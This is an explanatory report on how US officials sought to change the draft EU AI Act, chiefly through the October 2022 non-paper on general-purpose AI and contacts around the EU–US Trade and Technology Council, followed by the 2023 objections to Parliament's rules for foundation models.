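# How the US government sought to change the EU AI Act, and the role of the Trade and Technology Council

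## The draft AI Act, the Trade and Technology Council and the routes for American comments

In 2022 and 2023 US officials sent European governments and the European Commission written objections to the draft AI Act, the European Union's law regulating artificial intelligence. They objected mainly to the costs for companies and to the rules for general-purpose AI, which has many possible uses (for example, a large language model on which other firms build products). The two most important documents are an unofficial diplomatic paper (a "non-paper") from October 2022 and a State Department analysis from 2023. The non-paper is public in full, and in it the officials gave their cooperation with the EU in the EU–US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) as a reason for commenting. The State Department analysis is known only from press reports.

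### The making of the Act

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU (the Council), where the governments of the member states sit, must both approve them. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, and Parliament and the Council then each worked out its own version.

In the Council, the country that holds the rotating six-month presidency circulates revised drafts, known as compromise texts, until the governments agree on a negotiating position, called the "general approach". According to Brookings (2022), a Washington think tank, Slovenia proposed amendments to the first half of the Act in November 2021 and France to the second half in February 2022. The Czech presidency completed the text, and the Council adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022. Parliament voted on its position in June 2023.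 Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then agreed on a deal in December 2023, after closed talks called trilogues. The EU adopted the Act in spring 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year (Smuha, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*).

A foreign government has no vote at any of these stages, but it can try to persuade the people who do. Until April 2021, those people were in the Commission. For the next year and a half, they were mainly in the Council presidency and the national ministries, which were rewriting the text line by line. Members of Parliament were also worth approaching, since they had filed thousands of amendments by June 2022. During the trilogues, there were only a few negotiators worth persuading.

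The public record of these contacts is very uneven. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, notes that Parliament's lead negotiators on a law must declare their meetings with lobbyists, while diplomats in the Council need not. An EU official told Schyns that such contacts are entirely the responsibility of each member state. A paper sent privately to a ministry may therefore never become public unless someone leaks it.

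Members of the World Trade Organization could also comment publicly on the draft Act, because the EU notified it to the organisation in November 2021 as a possible technical barrier to trade. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) describes how China used this route in March 2022 to ask the EU to narrow its definition of AI and drop regulators' power to demand source code. The EU replied that its definition had to outlast changes in technology, and that regulators could see source code only on a reasoned request. The US raised the same two subjects in its non-paper seven months after China did.

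### Risk tiers, and a technology without a tier

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems into four risk tiers according to their use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and migration, would have to undergo a "conformity assessment", a check against the Act's requirements, before a company could sell them. According to Schyns, an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of all AI systems would fall into this tier. Chatbots and deepfakes counted as limited-risk, and people would have to be told that they were dealing with a machine or looking at a fake. Everything else, including spam filters and video games, counted as minimal-risk and faced no new obligations, only voluntary codes of conduct.

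General-purpose AI does not fit this scheme. The same language model belongs near the bottom when it drafts advertising copy and in the high-risk tier when it ranks job applicants, and it has no tier until somebody chooses a use. The proposal did not mention general-purpose AI, as AmCham EU, the lobby group for American companies in Europe, noted in its *AI Act updated position* (2022). The omission was deliberate. Minutes of Council meetings, which Schyns obtained through freedom-of-information requests, show that the Commission had thought a definition unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated".

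The gap was contentious because people disagreed about who should do the work of compliance. The drafts distinguish the provider, the company that develops a system and places it on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it (the 2022 drafts say "user"). For a purpose-built hiring tool the division is fairly simple, because the provider knows what the tool is for. With general-purpose AI, another firm often takes a large company's model and turns it into the hiring tool that the deployer uses.

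Google told the Commission in July 2022 that providers of general-purpose systems would find some of the high-risk requirements "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft argued that nobody can comply with rules for high-risk uses without knowing the use. Schyns replies that an exemption would leave the compliance costs to Europe's small and medium-sized firms, which are the most likely to build on other companies' models. Corporate Europe Observatory's report reflects the group's opposition to corporate lobbying, but the point is sound. A model's provider cannot assess a hiring tool it has never seen, and the firm that builds the tool cannot check the model's training data, which it never held. Any workable rule has to divide the duties between them, and that division determines how much each pays to comply.

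The concept of general-purpose AI entered the Council's text with the first compromise draft of November 2021. In 2022 the French presidency proposed requirements for providers of general-purpose systems, lighter than those for high-risk systems. According to the minutes, some governments welcomed the idea, while others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the law entirely. The general approach of December 2022 postponed the decision. Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would specify which ones, and how, in a later legal act, after a consultation and an impact assessment. Schyns estimated the delay at a year and a half or more. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) adds that the launch of ChatGPT, days before the Council adopted this position, gave the parallel debate in Parliament new force. The American non-paper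 thus reached Europe while the Council was still deciding how to treat general-purpose AI, and the State Department analysis followed after Parliament had taken its own position.

### The TTC and its limits

The United States and the EU announced the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) at their summit in June 2021, and it first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. Its five co-chairs were the Commission's executive vice-presidents Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis for the EU, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai for the United States. By January 2024, the TTC had met four times at this level, alternating between American and European venues, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Ten working groups of officials did the work between meetings.

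The co-chairs set out the groups' tasks in the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), and two of the groups had tasks that named AI. Working Group 1 was to coordinate on technical standards for emerging technologies, including AI. Working Group 6, which dealt with the misuse of technology, was to address social scoring and run projects on "trustworthy AI". Two other groups had tasks related to regulation. Working Group 5 was to exchange views on current and future rules, but for data and online platforms. Working Group 10, on global trade, was to help avoid "new and unnecessary technical barriers" in products and services based on emerging technology, so on paper it was the obvious place for a government that regarded the AI Act as a trade barrier to complain.

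None of these groups could change a law. In Pittsburgh the co-chairs agreed that the TTC's work was "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either side and should respect their different legal systems, and they repeated the reservation in the passage on trade barriers. The cover note to the Council of the EU's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) shows that the Commission sent the member states the draft results of the December 2022 meeting under the EU's procedure for "non-binding instruments". Congress had no formal role in approving what the TTC produced, according to the Congressional Research Service. Csernatoni (2023), in *Towards Strengthening the Transatlantic Tech Diplomacy*, approvingly calls the TTC a "socialising forum", because officials who meet regularly come to understand each other's rules, even when the results are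 slow and vague.

### The Joint Roadmap

The TTC's main product on AI was the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), a seven-page plan with an appendix. It is dated 1 December, and the co-chairs presented it on 5 December, one day before the Council of the EU adopted its general approach on the AI Act. The Roadmap has little to do with that text. It covers vocabulary and measurement, and mentions the Act only as an example of a risk-based approach and as one of several sources for shared terms.

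It has three streams of work. In the first, experts would agree on the meaning of words such as "risk", "harm", "bias" and "robustness", so that Americans and Europeans writing standards would use them in the same way. The second covers international technical standards and practical tools, including a public repository of methods for measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy. In the third, the two sides planned a tracker of known and emerging risks, based on data from real incidents, and tests whose results both could use. Each stream was to have its own expert group. Nextgov's *Emerging tech, misinformation dominate May transatlantic council talks* (2023) reported that these groups were added at the TTC meeting of May 2023.

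In the Roadmap, the two sides acknowledge that they "may have different views on regulatory approaches", and they name the differences: who should be responsible for assessing risk, who might be legally responsible for setting up a risk management system, and how much to leave to voluntary measures. On voluntary measures, the American example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which companies may follow or ignore, while the European example is a bill with binding duties. Schyns reads the words about responsibility for risk assessment as a thinly veiled reference to the dispute over general-purpose AI. That is plausible, given that American officials had raised exactly this question in writing a few weeks earlier, but the wording could equally refer to an older argument over whether companies may assess their own high-risk systems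 or need an outside inspector.

European consumer organisations took it in that second sense. In February 2023 they criticised the Roadmap for leaving open who should carry out risk assessments, and asked for independent third parties to do it. They worried more about the shared vocabulary. They pointed out that EU product safety and chemicals law already defines "safety" and "risk", and that only the EU's Court of Justice may interpret such terms. Other concepts were not yet settled, because the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act and standards bodies would fill in many details after its adoption. If the TTC defined "bias" first, and too narrowly, its definition might miss kinds of discrimination that EU law covers. The TTC would also have pre-empted lawmakers on both sides, since Congress had its own bills on algorithms.

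At a public event on the Roadmap, officials from NIST and from the Commission department responsible for the AI Act addressed part of the consumer groups' concern, though not in direct reply to them. The European Commission's *TTC Working Group 1* summarises their position as "Retaining full autonomy, TTC will not produce standards". That answers the fear that American and European officials would write the Act's technical standards between themselves. It is less reassuring about definitions, since the first action point on the same page is to agree on shared terminology. The Roadmap states that the repository of metrics "does not constrain or prejudge" regulation, but it makes no such promise about the vocabulary, which is meant to help in "identifying responsibilities, practices, and policies". An agreed glossary would not be binding, but a standards committee short of time might well copy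 from it, and it would then be a weak defence to say that the TTC had not legislated. The consumer groups were describing a risk, however, and had no example of it happening.

### Three routes to the text

An American official with a complaint about the AI Act could raise it in a TTC working group, leave it for ministers to raise with their counterparts around a TTC meeting, or send it in writing directly to the Commission and member state governments.

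Ministers had used their meetings in this way from the start. According to CCIA, an American association of technology companies, Raimondo announced before the Pittsburgh meeting that she would voice concerns about the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Business groups also lobbied the co-chairs. In March 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) published a letter to them listing specific concerns about the EU's plans for AI. The TTC meeting in Luleå, Sweden, two months later was part of the same route for American comments.

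The US reportedly sent its written objections of October 2022 directly to selected officials in some EU capitals and in the Commission. This account comes from Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022), which is based on a copy of the non-paper obtained by the Brussels news outlet. Euractiv adds that the non-paper repeated many of the ideas and much of the wording of comments the Americans had sent to EU lawmakers in March 2022. Schyns names the Czech presidency as a recipient. The document lists no addressees and the US mission in Brussels declined to comment, so the evidence for who received it comes from these two accounts. The U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) explains that many of its comments arise from "our growing cooperation in this area" under the TTC, and from concern that the Act might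 restrict that cooperation.

Writing to the capitals made practical sense because the Commission, which represented the EU in the TTC, no longer controlled the draft by the autumn of 2022. The governments in the Council now controlled it, but they had no seat among the TTC's co-chairs. The US Trade Representative also had a blunter and fully public tool, a yearly report on foreign trade barriers. The 2024 edition no longer mentioned the proposed AI Act, a change that TACD (2024), a forum of American and European consumer groups, welcomed.

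The Pittsburgh statement, the Joint Roadmap and the summary of the public event contain no sign that a TTC working group ever went through the Act's provisions. This is weak evidence, because these documents are statements of intent and publicity material rather than minutes, and consumer groups were complaining in early 2023 about how little the TTC published. Comments from an industry association also suggest that no such review took place. In October 2024, CCIA (2024) complained to the US Trade Representative that the TTC had so far "avoided contentious issues", including the AI Act, and urged the government to start using Working Group 10 to deal with them. CCIA wanted more pressure on Brussels, so it had an incentive to play down what Washington had already done. But it follows these talks professionally and would be unlikely to ask for a discussion that it knew had taken place.

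The closest thing to a record of a working group discussing the Act is a draft from before the first meeting. On 15 September 2021 the secretariat of the Council of the EU sent national delegates Working Group 1's proposed statement on AI, under the subject line "Artificial Intelligence Act". In this paper, *Trade and Technology Council WG1*, the United States noted "with interest" that the Commission had "already taken important steps" by proposing its framework, and both sides agreed on a list of common principles and a joint toolkit for evaluating facial recognition and other biometric identification. In the Pittsburgh version two weeks later, the United States only "notes" the Commission's proposal, and the list and the toolkit are gone. It is unclear which side asked for the cuts. Neither version refers to any article of the Act.

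## The October 2022 paper and its requests

The U.S. Government's non-paper is a list of drafting comments on the third compromise text, which the Czech presidency circulated in two parts in September 2022. U.S. officials praise the EU for "a thoughtful architecture" and then go through the draft under ten headings, mostly article by article. The first heading is cooperation between governments, and the fifth is general-purpose AI, which dominated the press coverage.

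### Date and recipients

Euractiv dates the non-paper to October 2022, but Schyns dates it to September. The document's only date is in its title, which refers to "the September 2022 Revisions", and Schyns may have relied on that.

The non-paper's contents suggest that both dates are partly right. The Czech presidency sent out the first part of its revision in mid-September, and the Austrian Parliament (2022) registered its copy on the 16th. The articles on general-purpose AI came only in the second part, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), on 23 September. In the non-paper, the American officials treat the second part as unwritten and urge the presidency to reconsider Articles 4a and 4b when it gets to them. They also object to the phrase "digital sovereignty", which the second part removed from the article on standards.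 They most likely drafted these passages in the week between the two parts and sent the paper in October, but they may have written them in October without having seen the second part, which was a restricted document.

Neither Euractiv nor Schyns, the two sources on who received the paper, gives the day it arrived. If it reached Prague before 23 September, the presidency could have read it before rewriting the articles on general-purpose AI. If it arrived in October, the Americans were commenting on superseded wording. By then the presidency was preparing a fourth compromise text, which it planned to present to national delegates on 25 October, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2022).

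According to Euractiv, many of the paper's ideas came from the American comments of March 2022. Those comments cannot have dealt with Articles 4a and 4b, which the French presidency first proposed in May. The presidency also revised the rule on regulators' access to source code that month, so the detailed American comments on that rule probably came after March too.

### What the draft would have required of providers

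Until May 2022, the Council's draft placed the duties on the company that put a general-purpose system to a regulated use or built it into a product with such a use. Draft Article 52a treated that company as the provider, and selling a general-purpose system did not by itself bring a company under the Act. The French presidency deleted this article and proposed Articles 4a to 4c in its place. It explained in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) that it wanted a better balance of duties between the seller of a general-purpose system and the company that put it to use.

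The American officials were commenting on the version in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), from July. Article 4a limited the duties of general-purpose systems mainly to those in Article 4b, and applied them even if a customer went on to train the model further. Article 4b covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Its provider would have had to:

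- run a risk management system and meet standards for training data;
- write technical documentation and keep it available to regulators for ten years;
- supply instructions that describe what the system can and cannot do;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- assess its own compliance, without an outside inspector, and register the system;
- monitor the system once it was on the market, and correct faults;
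- give firms that build high-risk products on it the information they need to comply.

The French presidency had left out automatic logs and human oversight, two of the high-risk requirements that depend most on how an organisation uses a system. Its May draft still required the provider's instructions to describe oversight measures, but the July version dropped that requirement too.

Small and medium-sized companies were also exempt from Article 4b. Article 4c exempted any provider that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and did not have sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. The American objection to "requiring all general purpose AI providers" to manage risks therefore overstated the requirement, though not by much for the companies that mattered most. The maker of a popular language model would have found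 it hard to claim that nobody would use it for high-risk purposes such as screening job applicants.

### "Limited visibility"

In the non-paper, the officials argue that the risk management duties would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible" because suppliers "may have limited visibility on the subsequent use" of their systems and on the context in which customers deploy them. They complain that Article 4b does not account for how much control a particular provider has over that use. They ask the presidency to separate the responsibilities and liability of the "original manufacturer" from those of the firms that use its system to develop and deploy high-risk AI.

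Whether the argument works depends on the duty. Most duties in Article 4b have one part that requires knowledge of the final product and another that concerns the model itself.

| Duty in the July draft | What depends on the final use | What the model's provider knows or controls |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Whom a failure would harm, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Known weaknesses of the model, and changes to its design |
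| Training data | Whether the data suit the people and places the product is for | How the company collected, labelled and checked the data |
| Technical documentation | The design of the finished product | The design and training of the model |
| Instructions | The purpose and setting of the product | Test results, known limits and computing needs |
| Accuracy and security | How accurate the product needs to be | Protection of the training data against tampering |
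| Monitoring after sale | Reports of failures in use | Correction of faults in the model |

The officials have a strong case on risk management, the duty they single out. The draft required providers to continuously identify risks, test the system against measures suited to its purpose, and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. An error rate that is tolerable for sorting customer emails would be unacceptable for grading exams. The July draft stated that general-purpose systems have no "intended purpose", and Article 4b required providers to read that phrase as any possible high-risk use. A provider would therefore have had to carry out this process for hiring, policing, education and every other listed high-risk use of a single model.

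Boine and Rolnick, two academics, describe the underlying problem in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (2023). The Act borrowed the idea of an intended purpose from product safety law, and adding general-purpose AI to such a law was "like trying to fit a square peg into a round hole". (They are wrong to say that policymakers decided to add such provisions only after the release of ChatGPT, since the French presidency's articles are six months older.)

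The argument is much weaker for the other duties. A company can document how it trained a model, report test results and protect its training data from tampering without knowing its customers' plans. The firm that builds the hiring tool usually cannot do any of these things. Even on risk management, the draft was milder than the American description suggested, because it covered only risks that a provider could reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information.

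How much a provider can see of its model's later uses also depends on how it sells the model. It may learn almost nothing about what customers do with a model they download and run themselves, but it can learn a good deal if they send requests to its own servers. OpenAI told the Commission in March 2023 that "learning by operating", which means releasing models and adjusting them based on how the public uses them, was very important to it, according to Perrigo (2023) in the Time article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. A company that works this way can see some later uses, though it may still not know what a customer's finished product does with the model's answers.

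The visibility argument therefore supports dividing the duties, as the officials requested, but not freeing the model's provider from all of them. The non-paper is little help in deciding how to divide them, because the officials name no duty that the original provider should keep.

### Trade secrets and the supposed exemption

The officials next ask for Articles 4b(5) and 4c to be removed to the extent that they require providers to disclose trade secrets to other companies. Including Article 4c looks like a mistake. Article 4b(5) did require providers to share "necessary information" with the firms building on their systems, but Article 4c did not deal with disclosure. It exempted providers from Article 4b if they excluded high-risk uses, so deleting it would have left American companies worse off.

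The worry about Article 4b(5) was more reasonable. The draft said that cooperation between companies should preserve trade secrets "as appropriate", but did not explain what happens when a firm cannot comply without learning one. Belgium saw the same problem and backed a Danish idea for solving it in the Council of the EU's *BE comments on second part of third compromise proposal on AIA* (10 October 2022). Providers of general-purpose systems would register them in the EU's database, and firms building on those systems could refer to the compliance information there, but only the authorities would see the sensitive details. The Americans asked for the provision to be deleted or clarified, and for compensation whenever a company had to disclose something.

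Press reports made these requests sound broader than they were. Euractiv wrote in its opening sentence that the United States was pushing for "a broader exemption for general purpose AI", and CEPA, a Washington think tank that republished the story, wrote of "broadening the exemption". The officials never ask for an exemption in this part of the non-paper. Further down, Euractiv describes the main request more accurately, as different liability rules for providers and for the firms that use their models in high-risk applications. The title of Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) is also too broad, since the passage quoted beneath it is only about risk management.

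The journalists had some grounds for their reading. Moving duties from the model's provider to its customers relieves the provider, and the officials did not say which duties should stay, so a government could have met their request by moving nearly all of them. Still, a request to divide responsibility leaves more room for compromise than a request for an exemption.

### Which systems count as AI, and which as high-risk

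The Americans wanted the Act to cover fewer systems. They complained that its definition of AI still included simple software such as "hand-crafted rules-based systems". In the July draft, one recital (a passage in the preamble that explains the law) excluded systems that only follow rules written by people, but another included "knowledge based" systems, whose contents human experts usually encode. The Americans liked the first recital and suggested moving its description of AI into Article 3, the binding list of definitions.

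The officials also offered, as a model, the definition of AI in US rules on the federal government's own use of it. That definition is longer than the European one but not obviously narrower. It covers any system that meets at least one of several criteria, such as learning from data or being "designed to think or act like a human". Another criterion, being "designed to act rationally", could easily cover the hand-written programs that the officials wanted to leave out.

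The officials' proposal on high-risk systems would have changed the structure of the Act. The EU had listed high-risk uses in an annex, and the Czech presidency had added a filter that would remove a listed system from the category if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The officials welcomed the filter but still wanted each system to be assessed individually. The assessor would consider the sources of threats, the system's vulnerabilities, and the likelihood and size of any harm. Companies would be able to appeal if they thought their systems had been wrongly classified as high-risk.

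The EU's approach already had the Commission weigh the likelihood and severity of harm when deciding whether to add a whole category of use to the list. Assessing every system separately would be more precise and could spare a harmless product in a listed category. It would also be slower and less predictable, and the results would depend heavily on who did the assessing. The officials do not say whether that should be the company or a regulator, or who would hear the appeals.

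### Cooperation with foreign authorities

The officials' first request concerned American government agencies rather than companies. The draft Act could apply to a foreign authority if European authorities used the output of its AI systems. Article 2(4) exempted law enforcement cooperation under international agreements. The officials considered this too narrow, because it did not cover border management and because much police cooperation takes place without a formal agreement. New agreements on AI would take years to conclude. The officials asked for an exemption covering a broader range of cooperation with democracies outside the EU.

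The non-paper also warns that in high-risk areas, "many U.S. government agencies will likely stop sharing" rather than risk wider disclosure of methods they keep secret. This is the closest it comes to a threat. It does not name an agency or a programme, so it is hard to tell how much cooperation was at stake.

The officials also proposed smaller changes in case the EU refused the wider exemption. The draft let police use live facial recognition and similar identification in public places to prevent a "specific and substantial threat". The officials wanted to replace "specific" with "credible", so as not to hamper cooperation on safety at major public events. A threat can be credible without anyone knowing its time or target, so the change would have allowed more surveillance. In a footnote presented as a point of grammar, they suggested a version of the sentence with neither word. They also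 proposed that, for cooperation with other democracies, an individual risk assessment such as the one NIST was developing should count as compliance with the Act.

### Source code, standards, the AI Board and films

The draft allowed regulators to demand a high-risk system's source code if access was "necessary" to check the system's compliance and if checks based on the provider's data and documentation had been exhausted or were insufficient. The officials did not oppose access altogether, but they wanted a definition of "necessary", a named body to decide, uniform rules across the EU and a right to object. They also wanted the code's owner to take part in the discussion, so that it could suggest ways of checking the system without opening the code, and they wanted regulators to return or destroy confidential material when they no longer needed it.

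The US officials worried that technical standards could be used to keep out foreign products unnecessarily. The draft told the Commission to request standards that would "strengthen the Union's digital sovereignty", and to involve "relevant European stakeholders". The officials wanted the first phrase deleted or defined. They also asked the EU to let its standards bodies draw on American standards or develop new ones jointly. Standards matter in a law like this one because they turn a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can test. The TTC's work on standards, which appeared in the Joint Roadmap weeks later, had a similar aim.

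The officials also wanted a say in how the EU would apply the Act. The draft created an AI Board to advise on standards and guidance, made up of the national regulators who would supervise American companies. The Board would have a standing sub-group for outside stakeholders. The officials asked for "like-minded international partners" to have a place at least in the sub-group, and added that the US government would welcome a chance to give input on the Board itself. They argued that this would prevent trade barriers.

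The officials made a more modest request about deepfakes. They feared that the duty to label manipulated images and sound might restrict artistic freedom, and they wanted the Act to make clear that a film could carry the notice in its credits rather than in on-screen captions. They also asked for clearer limits on the Act's reach outside the EU, and for enough time to accredit inspectors before the rules took effect. They warned that without that time, products that needed an outside inspection would reach the European market late.

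### The companies' papers

Parts of the section on general-purpose AI closely resemble what American companies were telling the EU that year. In April 2022 Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, said at a Politico conference that the balance of responsibility between users, deployers and providers "needs to be better distinguished". In the non-paper, the officials recommend "distinguishing the responsibilities" of manufacturers and users. Their phrase "technically difficult and in some cases impossible" is close to "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" in Google's July paper. Microsoft's letter to the Czech presidency that autumn relied on the same premise as the visibility argument.

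BSA, a software trade association, used similar language, saying that developers would face "significant and sometimes technically insurmountable requirements". Schyns does not make clear whether BSA said this to Corporate Europe Observatory, Schyns's organisation, or wrote it in its own campaign material.

The companies wanted more than the US government did, however. In September 2022, BSA (2022) led ten associations in urging the EU to reject proposals to include general-purpose AI in the Act. Microsoft saw "no need" for a section on the subject, and Google maintained that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". OpenAI made the same point about its language model GPT-3 in a seven-page paper that it sent to Commission and Council officials, also in September. Perrigo obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request. In it, OpenAI cited its own safety measures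 and asked for exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The non-paper contains none of these arguments or requests.

Schyns calls the non-paper "an unusually overt display of interference in European law-making", and notes that its requests had topped the lobbying priorities of Silicon Valley companies. The overlap shows that the US government took the industry's side on who should bear the duties, but it is weak evidence that companies supplied the text. Anyone who read Article 4b with a language model in mind would have noticed the problem of unknown uses, and European governments were using much the same vocabulary. The Czech presidency referred to "technical feasibility" in its revision of 23 September, and Belgium referred to the "distribution of responsibilities in the value chain" in its comments.

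If the Americans drafted their passage on general-purpose AI before 23 September, they could not have copied it from BSA's published joint statement, which came out on 27 September. Google's paper of 11 July was early enough to be a source, but Google sent it to the Commission, and Schyns had to obtain it through a freedom-of-information request. Schyns also found minutes of a July 2021 meeting at which Microsoft and a senior Commission official discussed the EU and US positions on the draft. They show that Microsoft was keeping track of the US government's position more than a year before the non-paper. Letters or drafts exchanged between the companies and US officials would be much better evidence of coordination, but Schyns cites none in the account of the non-paper.

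## The 2023 objections to rules for generative AI

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, said the chatbot had revealed a "blind spot" in European policy, according to the Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*. He had argued before the release that the law must cover such models. The Council had postponed the details, but Parliament wrote specific duties into its version of the law in spring 2023. Most of the new American objections were about that version.

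### Parliament's duties for model developers

Parliament created a separate category for the models behind products like ChatGPT. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, published before the final vote, gives Parliament's definition of a "foundation model" as one that is "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Members reached a political agreement on 27 April 2023, according to a CEPA commentary. The full Parliament adopted the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

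The central provision was Article 28b. Under the text that the European Parliament adopted, the provider of a foundation model would have had to:

- show that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
- use only datasets covered by appropriate data governance, including checks for bias and for the suitability of the sources;
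- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and assess them through extensive testing and methods such as evaluation with independent experts;
- follow standards for reducing energy use and waste, once such standards existed, and make the model's energy consumption measurable;
- write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for the firms building on the model, and keep the documentation available to regulators for ten years;
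- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

These duties would have applied even to models released free under an open-source licence. Providers of generative AI, which produces content such as text, images, audio or video, would have had three more: to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system, to build in safeguards against content that breaks EU law, and to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. They would not have had to publish the data itself, but the article did not specify how detailed the summary had to be.

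Other provisions covered dealings between companies. A firm that turned a general-purpose system into a high-risk one would legally become its provider, and the original provider would have to supply documentation, technical access or other help. The developer of a foundation model built directly into a high-risk system would have the same duty. Companies would have to disclose trade secrets only after taking all necessary steps to keep them confidential, which partly met the American complaint of October 2022. Article 28a also protected small firms from unfair contract terms. For example, if a large supplier imposed a term that shifted the Act's fines onto a start-up, the term would not be binding.

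Parliament's approach also addressed much of the "limited visibility" argument in the American non-paper, because most of the duties concerned the model itself and not its later uses. The duty to reduce foreseeable risks was a partial exception, since judging a model's risks to health or democracy requires imagining some uses for it. But the provider no longer had to treat its model as if it were intended for every high-risk use on the EU's list.

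### The Chamber of Commerce's March letter

American business groups began objecting before Parliament settled on these rules. On 21 March 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote to the five co-chairs of the TTC to complain about proposals for general-purpose AI, bans on entire classes of AI system, export restrictions and regulators' access to source code. It warned that applying the high-risk requirements to all general-purpose systems could deprive the EU of useful low-risk ones. The Chamber wanted lawmakers to return to the Act's original approach, which regulated specific uses.

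Parliament regulated foundation models regardless of how people used them, so the Chamber's main objection still applied, even though Parliament did not in the end apply the full high-risk requirements to every model.

### Two conversations in Luleå

The TTC met in Luleå, Sweden, on 30 and 31 May 2023, two weeks before Parliament's vote. According to the Borneo Bulletin's *EU’s AI policy will only benefit ‘Big Tech’, US warns*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story from October, Secretary of State Blinken met Commission officials there and objected to several of Parliament's proposals on generative AI. The story does not list the proposals, name the officials or give a source for this account.

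The Commission would take part in the trilogues, although it had not written the proposals and could not withdraw them. Blinken had the opportunity to raise the proposals with the Commission. Agence Europe's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council, Thierry Breton stresses importance of global rules* (2023) reported that he met Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, on 31 May, and that Breton stressed the need for "global rules" on AI.

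Blinken was diplomatic in public, telling reporters that the two sides had had a "very intensive and, I think, productive discussion" on AI, according to NY1's *U.S., EU working to develop voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023). He spoke mainly about a voluntary code of conduct that companies could sign up to while governments worked on laws.

The code was a European initiative. Mark Scott, who covered the meeting for Politico, described the code's origins to Hendrix in *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting* (2023). Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, told Scott that the Commission had written a two-page briefing note and that she had handed it to Commerce Secretary Raimondo over lunch. Scott called the code "a wonderful headline" with no detail behind it, and said it was still unclear whether the Commerce Department and the White House would agree to it.

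Vestager wanted a code because she thought the AI Act would come "obviously way too late". She told reporters that, even in the best case, it would take effect in two and a half to three years (Blenkinsop, *EU tech chief calls for voluntary AI code of conduct within months*). The code was to include non-binding standards on risk audits and transparency, and the EU and US planned to present it to the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023).

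Vestager announced the code at a public panel with company executives and campaigners. Raimondo told the same audience that the TTC's work would eventually be "folded into the G7", according to *Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report* (Ford, 2023). The official joint statement (White House, 2023) was more cautious, and its section on AI does not mention the code or the AI Act. The two sides agreed only to pay special attention to generative AI in their work on the Joint Roadmap, and to complement the Hiroshima process, the G7's own talks on AI. They also announced a list of 65 AI terms, with American and European interpretations and shared definitions. European consumer groups had expressed worries about this kind of glossary in February.

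Vestager had promised a draft within weeks. In October 2023, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, under the Hiroshima process. It is unclear how much of her two-page note is in the code.

The Luleå meeting therefore gave Blinken a chance to seek the changes he reportedly wanted to a European bill, and Vestager a chance to persuade the Americans to adopt a European draft. Scott saw this as a general pattern in which the Commission was trying to coax Washington towards European-style regulation, and Washington wanted the Europeans to take a harder line on China. He also said the joint statement's language on giving researchers access to platforms' data was "basically lifted word for word" from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

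The code was in some respects a compromise. The EU wrote its first draft, but a voluntary code suited the Americans, who had no prospect of passing a law soon. Vestager saw it as a stopgap until the Act applied, so her support for it was not a concession on the Act.

### A divided administration

Blinken's reported objections may not have represented the whole US government. During the week of the meeting, Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration was split, in a story excerpted in OODA Loop's *ChatGPT's Riskiness Splits Biden Administration on EU's AI Rules*. Some White House and Commerce Department officials supported the EU's proposed strong measures for products such as ChatGPT. National security officials and some in the State Department thought aggressive regulation would put the United States at a competitive disadvantage. As a result, the Americans came to Luleå without a coherent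 response to the EU's plans for generative AI.

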